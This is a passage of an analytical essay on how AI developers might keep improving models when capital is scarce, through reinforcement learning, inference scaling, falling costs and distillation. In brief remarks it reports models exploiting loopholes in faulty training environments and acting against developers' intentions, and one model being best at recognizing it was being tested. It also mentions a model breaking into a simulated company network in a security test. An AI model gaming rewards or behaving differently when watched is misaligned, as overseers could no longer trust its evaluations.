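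The Claude models gained 10.5 points in eight months with no measurable change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, in just under a year, while the loss barely changed. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI instead scaled up pretraining, using about ten times as much compute as for GPT-4. GPT-4.5 has the lowest loss of the four OpenAI models but scores 12 points below o3.

RL doesn't account for all of those 22 points, because o1 and o3 also reason at length before they answer, which GPT-4o doesn't. The loss figures have weaknesses too. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI measured loss on a small amount of text, and that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. But only a large error would reverse the order of o3 and GPT-4.5, and Anthropic's separate measurements show the same pattern.

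Mowshowitz observes that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart. Apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all of the company's progress over that time came from reasoning and from training after pretraining. Because OpenAI's spending on compute kept rising during those years, this shows that progress can continue without better base models, but not that it can continue without more money, which is much harder.

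### A break in the trend, or two

If RL made such a difference, overall progress should have sped up when developers began using it heavily. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models that don't reason.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tests whether the speedup is real. It fits eight kinds of curve, from a straight line to one that rises to infinity, to the early part of each data set and checks how well each predicts later models' results. On three of the four measures, the best predictor was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast.

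The three measures that showed a speedup focus heavily on math and programming, where answers are easy to check. The fourth, a coding test called WeirdML that allows only five submissions and no outside tools, showed no speedup, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models. This pattern is roughly what one would expect if RL caused the speedup, and it suggests that RL may help less with work that nobody can score automatically.

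Epoch AI can't separate the effects of RL from those of longer reasoning, because both arrived within a few months of each other. Its earlier *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dated the break to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning model. RL can't easily explain a break that early, but the date is imprecise because it was fitted to a few dozen noisy scores.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (nostalgebraist, 2024), a thread that continued after METR's study of Anthropic, looks at each company separately. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, while Anthropic's didn't double until late 2025. If both speedups had applied to AI research in general, the frontier would now be moving at four times its original pace, and it isn't. nostalgebraist therefore suggests that the second speedup may be the same one from RL, reaching Anthropic a year later.

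This seriously challenges METR's view that AI labor caused most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. A one-time gain from RL would also help much less in a freeze than AI researchers who keep getting better. But delayed RL doesn't explain everything. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had already gained 7.6 points on its predecessor by February 2025 with the same pretraining loss, so Anthropic was getting something out of RL well before its break. Anthropic's pretraining loss also began falling faster in 2026, which RL can't explain. Perhaps RL caused much of the break in late 2025 and other factors caused what followed, which would fit METR's own guess that AI labor mattered less at first.

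A comment on the LessWrong post *thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* gives a reason to expect the effect to run out. Developers could increase RL compute very quickly while it was a small fraction of pretraining compute. The commenter guesses that the two were already almost equal for xAI's Grok 4 and possibly for GPT-5. Once they are equal, RL compute can grow only as fast as the whole compute budget, and the rapid increase will have moved the long-run trend forward by less than a year. Epoch's index shows no such slowdown as of November 2026, but this year's improvements in base models could be hiding one.

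### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues tried to measure how far more RL takes a given model. They used more than 400,000 hours of chip time, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters learning to solve math problems, and tested it on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. They found that the share of attempts that succeed follows an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) ÷ (1 + (C_mid ÷ C)^B)

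R(C) is the success rate after an amount C of RL compute, and R₀ is the rate at the start. A is the ceiling, the rate the model would approach with unlimited compute. C_mid is the compute at which the success rate is halfway from R₀ to A. The exponent B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

Suppose A is 0.61 and B is 2, close to the values for ScaleRL, the group's best recipe. Let R₀ be 0.21 and C_mid be 4,000 chip-hours, both invented values.

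| RL compute (chip-hours) | Success rate | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 29% | |
| 4,000 | 41% | 12 points |
| 8,000 | 53% | 12 points |
| 16,000 | 59% | 6 points |
| 32,000 | 60% | 2 points |
| 64,000 | 61% | under 1 point |

A developer with these results should stop at around 16,000 chip-hours. After that, it needs something that raises the ceiling.

In the experiments, calculating the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling of a baseline recipe from 0.52 to 0.61. A different rule for turning scores into adjustments also raised it, as did larger batches and longer reasoning, although the last two slowed early progress. Using a larger model raised it substantially. Llama 4 Scout, which uses 17 billion parameters at a time, surpassed the 8-billion-parameter model's results with a sixth of the RL compute.

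Other choices mostly affected speed, such as how the training process averages its adjustments over a batch. Another was letting the chips that generate attempts keep working while others update the model, so fewer sit idle.

The group lists the selection of practice problems among the choices that affect only speed, but one selection rule, dropping problems that the model already solves at least 90% of the time, raised the ceiling in its own test. When the group removed improvements one at a time from the finished recipe, the ceiling hardly changed in most cases, and even repeated runs of the same recipe differed by about 0.02. A good recipe seems to work mainly by avoiding mistakes that would keep the model below a ceiling it could otherwise reach. The larger model had a higher ceiling under the same recipe.

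This is not a general limit on RL, for two reasons. A success rate can't exceed 100%, so any curve of this kind has to flatten. Each curve also holds for one model and one set of training problems, so a developer that adds harder or more varied problems starts a new curve. The study can't show how many times that would work on the same base model.

The most useful result for a developer short of money may be that the curves are predictable. The group fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of its largest run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. The fitted curves could also identify recipes that looked better early on but turned out worse later. A developer could therefore abandon a poor RL run early and test recipes at a fraction of full scale.

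### New abilities or better odds

Yang Yue and colleagues argued in 2025 that RL only makes a model more reliable at things it can already do, which would easily explain a ceiling. They compared base models with RL-trained versions, counting a problem as solved if any of k attempts succeeded. The RL versions solved more problems with one attempt, but with many attempts, often in the hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them.

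The arithmetic explains how that can happen. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem on each attempt, it solves the problem at least once in k attempts with probability

1 − (1 − p)^k

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. With 256 attempts at each, it will almost certainly solve both. If RL raises its success rate to 80% on the first problem and lowers it to zero on the second, the model does far better with one attempt but worse with 256. Yue and colleagues concluded that RL had concentrated the model's attempts on solutions the base model could already find, and had made those attempts somewhat less varied.

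One of the two main replies, from Wen and colleagues, also in 2025, is that a base model given hundreds of attempts will often reach the right answer through bad reasoning, especially when the answer is a short number. They found that the base model's advantage disappears when the reasoning must also be correct.

The other reply is that the RL runs were too short. ProRL trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 16,000 chip-hours on a mix of reasoning tasks, and Khatri and colleagues describe it as finding solution strategies beyond the base model's abilities. But a small base model leaves a lot of room for improvement, so ProRL may be weak evidence of what longer training does for a frontier model. Khatri and colleagues' own, much larger run doesn't settle the question either, because they measured the average success rate and not what the base model could do with hundreds of attempts.

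Even if Yue and colleagues are right, greater reliability can amount to a new capability in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 100-step task 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, that rises to 90%. A model that succeeds once in hundreds of attempts is also of no use to someone who can't check them all.

The dispute matters more for how long the gains can last. If RL can only draw out skills the base model learned in pretraining, a developer in a long freeze will eventually run out of them. Gains could continue beyond that point if RL can build new skills on top of those it has just taught.

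### One score for thousands of words

Toby Ord raises a different objection in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*. He argues that developers turned to RL as progress in scaling up pretraining stalled, and that models learn very little from RL for the compute it uses.

A model gets feedback on every token, or short piece of text, in pretraining, but only once per attempt in RL with a right-or-wrong score. Attempts in the study by Khatri and colleagues could run to about 14,000 tokens, and a yes-or-no result carries at most one bit of information. If the model fails 99% of the time, the average result carries only 0.08 bits, because failure was almost certain. Longer tasks make this worse, since an agent may work for hours and receive a single score.

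Charts that OpenAI released with o1 also suggest that accuracy rises slowly with RL compute. Each tenfold increase in RL compute raised accuracy on a math contest about half as much as a tenfold increase in reasoning at the time of use. It typically takes about 100 times as much reasoning to raise a model's accuracy from 20% to 80%, so achieving the same gain through RL alone would take about 10,000 times as much RL compute.

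The weak point in Ord's argument is that bits differ in value. Most pretraining feedback is about details such as the next word on an ordinary web page, while one bit in RL can show whether a whole proof or program works. The gains from GPT-4o to o3 show that a small amount of this feedback can improve a model a great deal. Developers may also find ways to score the steps within an attempt, which Khatri and colleagues suggest for future work.

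But Ord is probably right about the direction. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, RL on existing models offered comparable gains for a tiny fraction of the cost "for a time". The scores above give a rough idea of how that could end. Call the compute for pretraining GPT-4o one unit, and assume that RL for o3 took 0.3 units, the top of the range that Epoch AI assumed for the o-series. The move from GPT-4o to o3 then added 22 points for 0.3 units. o3 scored 6.5 points higher than o1 and, according to Khatri and colleagues, used more than ten times as much RL compute. If each further tenfold increase also added 6.5 points, the first would take 2.7 more units and add about 2.4 points per unit, and the second would take 27 more units and add about 0.2 points per unit. The second would be much worse than pretraining, since GPT-4.5 scored 10 points more than GPT-4o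 for about nine extra units, or 1.1 points per unit.

These estimates are products of several guesses, and they leave out better methods and longer reasoning. Still, they show why RL can be a bargain at small scale but lose that advantage as it grows.

### Attempts and environments

RL compute has grown. Khatri and colleagues estimate that xAI increased it between Grok 3 and Grok 4 by about as much as OpenAI did between o1 and o3. Two tenfold increases would take RL compute from 3.75% of pretraining compute to 3.75 times pretraining compute.

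Developers rarely publish the split between pretraining and RL compute for newer models. The best recent public figure is McCandlish's upper limit of 10^26 operations per model for most 2026 Claude models, including RL, or about $220 million each. RL may cost more than its operation count suggests, because chips generating text one token at a time often do less useful arithmetic per hour than chips running pretraining.

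Generating attempts gets expensive as the tasks get longer. With 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, one pass through the tasks takes 160,000 attempts. If an attempt at a math problem costs 10 cents, the pass costs $16,000. If an attempt at a day-long software project costs $50, it costs $8 million. (These prices are invented.)

The developer also has to build RL environments, each of which consists of a task, the software in which the model works on it, and a program that scores the result. An environment for a math problem can be a question and an answer, but one for office work might be a copy of a company's email and accounting systems, with files and fictional colleagues. According to 机器之心, Anthropic runs thousands of RL environments. In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on them over the following year. That much money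 would pay for at least four training runs of 10^26 operations, so environments could cost more than the training that uses them.

If an RL environment's scoring program has a loophole, heavy RL trains the model to exploit it. 机器之心 reports that Kaplan links faulty environments to some recently reported alignment incidents, in which models acted against their developers' intentions.

When capital tightens, environments have an advantage over chips because a developer can reuse them with its next base model. But once a model solves a task nearly every time, it can learn almost nothing more from it, which is why ScaleRL drops such problems. A developer that relies on RL to keep improving one base model therefore needs a steady supply of harder tasks, which usually take more skilled people to write and check. AI systems could do some of that work, but someone still has to make sure that the scores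 measure what they are supposed to.

### Whether a new base model is needed

Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, regards pretraining as the source of most of a model's intelligence, and writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) that other methods are mostly "harnessing" what it produces. Larsen, Lifland and Westover, in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (2026), are less sure that RL needs better base models. They find it plausible that today's base models are good enough for later training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then find ways to build still smarter systems.

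Both views fit the record up to 2025, because a developer can keep getting gains from a base model for years without exhausting them. 机器之心 reports 2026 figures that add a little evidence. Between June and August, Anthropic's score rose 4.7 points from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, while pretraining loss fell only from 0.250 to 0.248. Opus 5.5 scored 177.4, slightly above an internal model from August that had a lower loss. So training after pretraining still matters a lot. Over the five months from Fable 5 to Anthropic's best internal model in November, however, the score rose 16.4 points and the loss fell to 0.225. The score rose about 3.3 points a month over that period, compared with 2.4 when the loss hardly changed. One short interval can't establish a rate, and some of the difference may come from better RL, but the comparison suggests that a developer stuck with one base model would keep improving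 for a while, but more slowly.

Better base models don't necessarily bring equally large gains in capability, either. According to 机器之心, METR found that OpenAI's capability scores had not accelerated nearly as much as its pretraining loss.

Base models and RL are probably complements. A better base model succeeds at more tasks, which gives RL more successful attempts to reinforce. A smaller model that is just as good uses less compute per attempt. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the larger model reached a higher performance ceiling with less RL compute. If this holds at the frontier, a developer that stopped pretraining would save money now but make its later RL less productive.

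It would also have less to reallocate than in 2024. If RL takes 3.75% as much compute as pretraining, a developer that cancels its next pretraining run can increase RL compute almost 28-fold. If the two use equal compute, it can only double RL compute. At roughly 6.5 points per tenfold increase, doubling would add about 2 points, which is less than two months of progress at Epoch's average rate.

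Kaplan expects a cap on pretraining would push developers towards smaller, cheaper base models with very heavy RL, and a shortage of capital would create similar incentives. That could make the models less safe as well as less capable. In Anthropic's automated tests for misaligned behavior, where lower scores are better, four models that went through the same later training scored, from the weakest base model to the strongest, 3.19 (Haiku 5.5), 3.10 (Sonnet 5.5), 2.79 (Opus 5.5) and 2.67 (Fable 5.2). Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 was also the best at recognizing that it was being tested.

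## Buying capability with more computation per question

A developer that can't afford a better base model or much more RL can still use more computation each time it runs its existing models. It pays for this inference scaling per question, so it can spend heavily on a few problems and very little on the rest.

### Reasoning, repetition, search and teams

A language model does roughly the same amount of computation for every token it writes, so the simplest way to use more computation on a question is to let the model write more before it answers. Writing 10,000 tokens of reasoning instead of 100 takes about 100 times the computation. Models trained with reinforcement learning use the extra tokens to try an approach, find a mistake and start again. Long reasoning is slow, though, because each step depends on the ones before it.

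Repeated attempts can run in parallel. The earlier formula, 1 − (1 − p)^n, gives the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds when each has probability p of success. If p is 5%, that chance is about 50% with 14 attempts, 92% with 50 and 99% with 90. Fifty attempts use 50 times as much computation as one, and going from 92% to 99% takes another 40 attempts.

Search can use less computation than repeated full attempts because it checks partial solutions. Suppose a proof takes ten steps and the model gets each one right 60% of the time. A complete attempt succeeds only 0.6% of the time, so the model would need about 165 attempts on average, or 1,650 steps. If a checker could identify each wrong step immediately, the model would retry only that step and need about 17 steps on average.

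A team of agents divides a problem among many copies of a model. One copy might plan the work while others try different approaches or check the results for errors. If the copies share what they find, they can avoid repeating approaches that have already failed.

### Why the checker matters

The formula gives the chance that a right answer is somewhere in the pile. Somebody still has to find it.

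The same model, right 5% of the time, could be paired with a checker that accepts every right answer but also 10% of wrong ones. Each attempt would then have a 5% chance of producing a right answer that passes and a 9.5% chance of producing a wrong one that passes. The first answer to pass would therefore be right only 34% of the time, however many attempts the developer pays for. If the checker accepted only 0.1% of wrong answers, the first answer to pass would be right 98% of the time.

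Without a checker, a developer can sample many answers and choose the most common one. This works well when the right answers match and the wrong ones vary. But if the model gives the right answer 5% of the time and one particular wrong answer 20% of the time, taking more samples makes that wrong answer more likely to be chosen.

The formula also applies to one problem at a time, so using an average success rate can be misleading. In 2024 Bradley Brown and colleagues gave a coding model repeated attempts at real software problems, with tests to check its work. It solved 15.9% of them in one attempt and 56% in 250. With a 15.9% chance on every problem, it would have solved practically all of them in 250 attempts, so its chance on many must have been close to zero. On tasks with no automatic check, choosing an answer by voting or with a learned scoring model stopped improving results after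 a few hundred attempts, even though further attempts kept producing right answers.

Using more computation per question suits computer-checked proofs, programs with good tests and hacking exercises, where answers are easy to check. It doesn't suit business plans, because nobody can easily tell which of 50 plans is best.

### Training less and thinking more

Researchers were trading training compute for inference compute before reasoning models existed. In 2021, Andy Jones trained programs to play the board game Hex and found that about 15 times as much search during play could make up for a tenfold cut in training compute.

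Charlie Snell and colleagues did the best-known study with language models in 2024. They gave a small version of Google's PaLM 2 competition math problems and let it use extra computation in two ways, by searching with a model that scored each step and by revising its earlier answers. Choosing the method to suit each problem's difficulty was about four times as efficient as making many attempts and keeping the best one. With the same total compute, the small model often did better than one about 14 times its size on easy and medium problems. On the hardest problems, which the small model almost never solved, extra inference helped very little and the larger model did better.

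The comparison also depends on how much people will use the model. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D operations, and running it takes about 2 × N operations per token. Let U be the number of tokens the model would produce over its lifetime in ordinary use. A model M times larger, trained on the same text, costs M times as much to train and to run. For the same total, the developer could keep the smaller model and use k times as many tokens on every question, where

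k = M + 3 × (M − 1) × D ÷ U

For a model ten times larger:

| Lifetime use compared with training text | Extra tokens affordable per question with the smaller model |
|---|---|
| a hundredth | 2,710 times |
| a tenth | 280 times |
| equal | 37 times |
| ten times | 13 times |

A developer with only a few questions to answer can use a smaller model and have it think for a very long time about each one. For a heavily used service, the larger model becomes cheaper once the smaller one needs more than a little extra thinking per question. The formula wrongly assumes that all operations cost the same, but this pattern should still hold.

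### Upfront costs and costs per use

The same trade can be calculated in dollars. Suppose that $5 of extra reasoning per question, an invented figure, would match the gain from one more training run of 10^26 operations, which would cost roughly $220 million. A research program with 10,000 hard questions could spend $50,000 on reasoning and get the same gain without the training run. But $220 million would cover only 44 million questions, and a billion users asking one question a day would ask that many in about an hour.

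Inference scaling is attractive when capital is scarce. Developers have to pay for a training run before they know how good the model will be, often with investors' money, while a customer with a valuable problem can pay directly for the extra reasoning. A developer can also move chips from other work for a few days without signing a lease for years.

Using more computation for every question would require much more capacity. OpenAI already uses about half its compute for inference, so if every request used ten times as much and the rest stayed the same, its total need would rise 5.5-fold. More efficient serving can absorb part of such an increase. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold over the past year, while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. Most of the increase would still require more chips, which would cost more to finance when capital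 is tight.

A developer that couldn't get the chips it needed would probably ration its best performance by price. Ord told 80,000 Hours that the era when everyone could use the same AI, just as everyone drinks the same Coke, was over. OpenAI was then introducing a subscription tier at ten times the usual price, and Ord expected more such pricing as inference scaling continued.

### A theorem and a break-in

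The most striking example so far is a mathematical proof that OpenAI published in September 2026. It solves the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for a single agent.

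OpenAI's August figures put AI use at a little over $600 and about 25 agent-hours per researcher per working day, or about $24 per agent-hour. At that rate, the proof would have cost around $21 million at list prices. This estimate is very crude because it mixes a median with an average, and agents working on a major open problem may use far more computation per hour than agents checking on training runs. Even at several times that price, the search would have cost less than a training run of 10^26 operations.

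A computer could check the finished proof, so OpenAI didn't need to trust any single agent. How much the agents found for themselves is disputed. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of unpublished work he had done with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the result depended partly on the pair's work, which the compute bill doesn't include.

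OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network at a median cost of $168. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, reported this in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026). The model succeeded in every completed run, but its safeguards were off, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model some extra starting access.

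OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never broke into the network. If p is zero, the formula for repeated attempts gives zero for any n, and if p is very small, the number of attempts needed becomes impractically large. The $168 was enough because OpenAI had already paid to train a model capable of the task. A developer that stopped training could buy many more results of this kind from its existing models, but only on problems those models are capable of solving.

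### Where the curves flatten

METR measures the length of task a model can complete half the time, letting the model work until more computation stops helping. Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses a METR chart of task length against spending to calculate what each model costs per hour of human work replaced. The essay dates from December 2025, so its models are old, but few public sources show the shape of these curves as clearly.

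Human engineers cost about $120 an hour however long the task is, but a model's hourly cost varies with the length of the task. At first, extra spending lets the model complete more than proportionally longer tasks, until it reaches the length at which its hourly cost is lowest. After that the returns diminish, and eventually spending more adds almost nothing to the length of task the model can complete.

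| Model | Cost per hour of human work | Where on the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | cheapest point |
| Grok 4 | $13 | start of the plateau |
| GPT-5 | $13 | tasks of about 45 minutes |
| GPT-5 | $120 | tasks of 2 hours |
| o3 | $40 | cheapest point |
| o3 | $350 | its longest tasks, about 1.5 hours |

For GPT-5, that means about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task. Spending rose about 25-fold for tasks less than three times as long, and the model still failed half the time on the two-hour tasks. Ord suspects that the chart overstates the OpenAI models' prices, perhaps several-fold. Correcting for this would move a model's whole curve towards lower costs but wouldn't change its shape.

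The performance of newer models may level off at larger compute budgets. AISI says in *Optimal stopping* (2026) that tests with a fixed compute budget can systematically underestimate what agents can do, especially newer ones. Some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens. At an illustrative $10 per million tokens, an evaluation using 300 million would cost $3,000, so evaluators have a financial reason to work out when to stop.

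Models have only fairly recently become able to keep improving their results when given more compute per task than they used in training. Tillman expects these gains to extend further as developers get better at coordinating many agents and at managing the text a model has in view during a long task. If so, a developer in a freeze could get more from its existing models by improving the software around them, without another training run, and this might be one of the cheapest improvements available to it. But there is little public evidence of how much compute can now be added before results stop improving, and a few successes on famous problems aren't enough to determine how often similar spending produced nothing.

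### The falling price of a fixed capability

Performance that needs expensive reasoning today usually costs much less a year later. Estimates of the drop vary enormously, partly because people measure different prices.

In an early estimate based on price per token, Epoch AI found that the price of matching a given model's benchmark performance had fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the performance level. But a reasoning model can cost less per token and still cost more per answer, because it generates many more tokens.

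Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, therefore multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price of those tokens. Their price data run from April 2024 to November 2025. They kept only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score, then fitted

ln(price of running the benchmark) = a + b × performance + c × t

where t is time in years and c gives the yearly change in price at constant performance. They found that prices fell 5- to 10-fold a year on tests of science, math and programming. The programming estimate is the shakiest, with just 19 models behind it.

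Some of that fall came from cheaper chips and from competition, which forced developers to accept lower margins. To remove the effect of competition, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can download and serve these, so no one can charge much more than the cost of running them. After they divided out the fall in hardware prices, a decline of about threefold a year remained. They attribute it to algorithmic progress in a broad sense that includes better training data and distillation.

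*The plunging price of thought* (Roodman 2026), written for Epoch AI, finds that the lowest price of reaching given scores on five benchmarks in math, science and games of skill has fallen faster, by about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year, since 2023. Roodman and Bye (2026) report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* that an o3 model released in January 2025 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, for $0.30 a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for $0.0004 a question.

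The price in that example fell much faster than average, dropping 725-fold in a year and a half, or more than 80-fold a year. Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a level of performance, at about 75-fold a year. Two years later, they fall about 4.7-fold a year. Roodman and Bye suggest that the first developer to reach a level can briefly charge a premium, which competition then removes.

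Average rates of cost decline also obscure long periods of little change. According to TechSpot's *The cost of AI performance is falling so fast* (2026), the cost of a given level of performance on FrontierMath, a set of very hard math problems, hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, then dropped sharply in mid-2026. A developer who needs a particular capability could therefore wait a long time for it to become affordable.

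The lowest estimate comes from *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026), which covers 3,208 models from 86 providers. Adjusted for quality, posted prices fell by 0.73 log points a year, or roughly half. Zhu's index follows prices across the market, while Roodman follows the cheapest model at each level, and most buyers don't switch to the cheapest model every month. Zhu also finds that the price per completed task stopped falling, because reasoning models increased token use faster than token prices fell. The index is fragile, since leaving out benchmarks whose questions may have leaked into training data alters the estimated yearly price change by a factor of about 1.6, even though it hardly changes the ranking of models.

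The threefold estimate is probably the most useful of these for a period of tighter capital, because it excludes the effects of cheaper chips and thinner margins, both of which could reverse. In a reply to Roodman and Bye, Nils H. Lehr asks how much of the fall in prices comes from investors covering AI companies' losses. If much of it does, prices would rise when those investors left, even if the technology didn't change.

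### Ord and Denain on whether the burden lasts

The newest capabilities are getting more expensive, even as known ones get cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues find that the cost of running frontier models on benchmarks rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the models were larger and reasoned for longer. Toby Ord and Jean-Stanislas Denain of Epoch AI disagree about how much this matters.

Ord's argument goes roughly like this.

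1. Most of the benefit of RL comes from teaching models to make good use of longer reasoning.
2. RL itself gives poor returns for the compute it uses.
3. So as pretraining slows and cheap RL runs out, progress will depend increasingly on inference.
4. A developer pays for inference at every use and can't spread the cost over more users, as it can with training.
5. The most capable models will therefore become impractically expensive for much of the work they could do.

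Ord finds moderate evidence in METR's chart that this was already happening. The models that could do longer tasks also cost more per hour of equivalent human work, and for some that cost was close to human wages. If so, the length of tasks that models can do would increasingly exceed the length that anyone could afford to use them for.

In Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), Denain accepts much of Ord's argument, including that RL makes new tasks possible largely by letting models work at greater length, but questions whether the cost burden persists. Ord compared models that were at the frontier when they were released, which shows what a capability costs when it first appears but not what it costs later.

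On FrontierMath, o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% of the problems in April 2025. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million for the same score. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold a year. Denain very roughly estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of performance generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year. A task that first costs $50,000 would cost $500 two years later at the faster rate and $2,000 at the slower one.

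Denain also doubts Ord's estimate that RL needs 10,000 times more compute to match the gain from 100 times more reasoning. The OpenAI charts behind the estimate have few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and they describe early RL methods. With Khatri and colleagues' ScaleRL recipe, performance improved more than twice as steeply with compute as with an older method, although at a much smaller scale than o1 or o3.

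METR's data may not show that hourly costs are rising either. Across successive frontier models, the cost of a task at the model's 50% horizon has not risen relative to what a human would charge. Even if spending were limited to 1/32 of the human cost, the length of task that models can complete would have doubled about every three months, which suggests that high spending explains little of the trend.

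When Gundlach and colleagues held the cost of running a test constant, progress on GPQA Diamond was about half as fast, so much of the apparent improvement accompanied higher spending. Holding cost constant made much less difference on math and programming, possibly because reinforcement learning improved the models without making each answer more expensive. A developer that had to freeze its spending per question would therefore lose more in some fields than in others.

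Denain is more convincing about known capabilities, and even a fairly slow price decline would make the burden Ord describes temporary for any given task. Ord's point holds better at the frontier, where the newest capabilities are always at their most expensive. Denain also concedes that prices may not keep falling so fast. Very small models may never manage general agentic work, and heavily distilled ones tend to be brittle in ways that benchmarks don't show.

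Scarce capital, which neither addressed, makes the burden last longer. Suppose a new capability costs 100 times what most users would pay. If prices fall tenfold a year, they wait two years. If capital tightened and only the threefold yearly gain from better methods remained, they would wait more than four. Even that gain depends on developers continuing to train new, smaller models, often on the outputs of larger ones.

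## Distillation and its dependence on stronger teacher models

Developers make many of their cheap models by distillation, training a small student model on the outputs of a larger teacher. A developer with little money can also distill a model that someone else spent heavily to build. This can save a great deal of money, but only if someone has already built the teacher.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

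In ordinary pretraining, a model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and its penalty depends only on the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. Suppose a text reads "The vet examined the dog". Ordinary training treats "dog" as right and everything else as equally wrong. A good teacher might give "dog" 40%, "cat" 30%, "horse" 10% and "invoice" almost nothing. In the original form of distillation, the student learns to match all of these probabilities. Its loss on each token is

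−Σ p(a) × ln q(a)

where the sum runs over every possible token a, p is the teacher's probability and q is the student's. The student therefore learns from each token which wrong answers were nearly right.

Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues popularized distillation in 2015. Researchers still disagree about why it works so well. The teacher's outputs may carry information about which wrong answers are nearly right, or they may just provide a less noisy training signal.

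This form requires access to the teacher's probabilities, which companies rarely give to outsiders. The other form needs only the teacher's written answers, which anyone who can use the teacher can collect. The student trains on them much as it would on any other text. Strictly speaking, only the first form is distillation, but most people now use the word for both.

Either form can take far less compute than discovering the same behavior. If a model solves a hard problem once in 100 attempts, and each attempt takes 14,000 tokens, it has to generate about 1.4 million tokens for each success in RL. A teacher that reliably solves the problem can supply a solution in 14,000 tokens, and the student gets feedback on every token. The student can also learn from solutions to problems it never solves by itself, which RL can't teach it to solve. Its developer avoids paying for the failed experiments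 that went into the teacher.

### From style to reasoning

Early attempts to copy ChatGPT this way were disappointing. In 2023 Arnav Gudibande and colleagues trained open models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters often judged the results about as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of knowledge, coding and reasoning, the models hardly improved except on tasks that the training data covered well. They had mostly learned to reproduce ChatGPT's confident, well-organized style. Gudibande and colleagues concluded that building a better base model would help more than collecting more answers to imitate.

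Reasoning models produce more useful training data for student models because their traces include the steps, checks and corrections that lead to an answer, not only the answer itself. In early 2025, Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues trained an open model with 32 billion parameters on just 1,000 problems with traces from a Google model, and it beat OpenAI's o1-preview on competition math.

A thousand examples can't teach a model much mathematics, so the base model must already have learned most of what it needed, and training on the traces taught it to use that knowledge. The student's ability also depended heavily on its pretraining in the 2023 result, so the two findings conflict less than they first seem to. A developer without a good base model would still have to train one or use one that another company has released.

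### Who pays for the teacher

The most careful study of the costs comes from Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. The group, mostly at Apple, trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, using the form of distillation that matches probabilities. They found that a student's loss follows

student loss = teacher loss + g × (A ÷ N^α + B ÷ D^β)^γ

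N is the student's number of parameters and D the number of tokens it trains on. A, B and the exponents are fitted constants. The last bracket shrinks as the student gets larger or trains on more tokens. The factor g depends on how good the teacher is, both in absolute terms and compared with what the student could achieve by ordinary training. The teacher's size and training data affect the student's loss only through the teacher's loss.

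A better teacher lowers the first term but raises g, because its predictions are harder for the student to match. As the teacher improves, the student improves up to a point and then gets worse, which researchers call the capacity gap. With invented numbers, a small student might reach a loss of 2.75 with a teacher at 2.6, improve to 2.65 with a teacher at 2.4, and worsen to 2.68 with a teacher at 2.2. A larger student, or one that trains for longer, can benefit from a better teacher.

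To compare distillation fairly with ordinary training, a developer has to decide which of the teacher's costs to count. With the approximations used earlier for training and running a model, the total number of operations is

6 × N × D + 2 × N_T × D + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T and D_T are the teacher's parameters and training tokens. The first term is for training the student, the second for running the teacher over the student's text, and the third for training the teacher. Take a student with 10 billion parameters that trains on 2 trillion tokens, and a teacher with 100 billion parameters that trained on 10 trillion. At the prices used earlier, when 10^25 operations cost about $22 million:

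| Costs counted | Operations | Cost | Tokens the student could train on without a teacher for the same money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student only | 1.2 × 10^23 | $0.3 million | 2 trillion |
| Student, and running the teacher | 5.2 × 10^23 | $1.1 million | 8.7 trillion |
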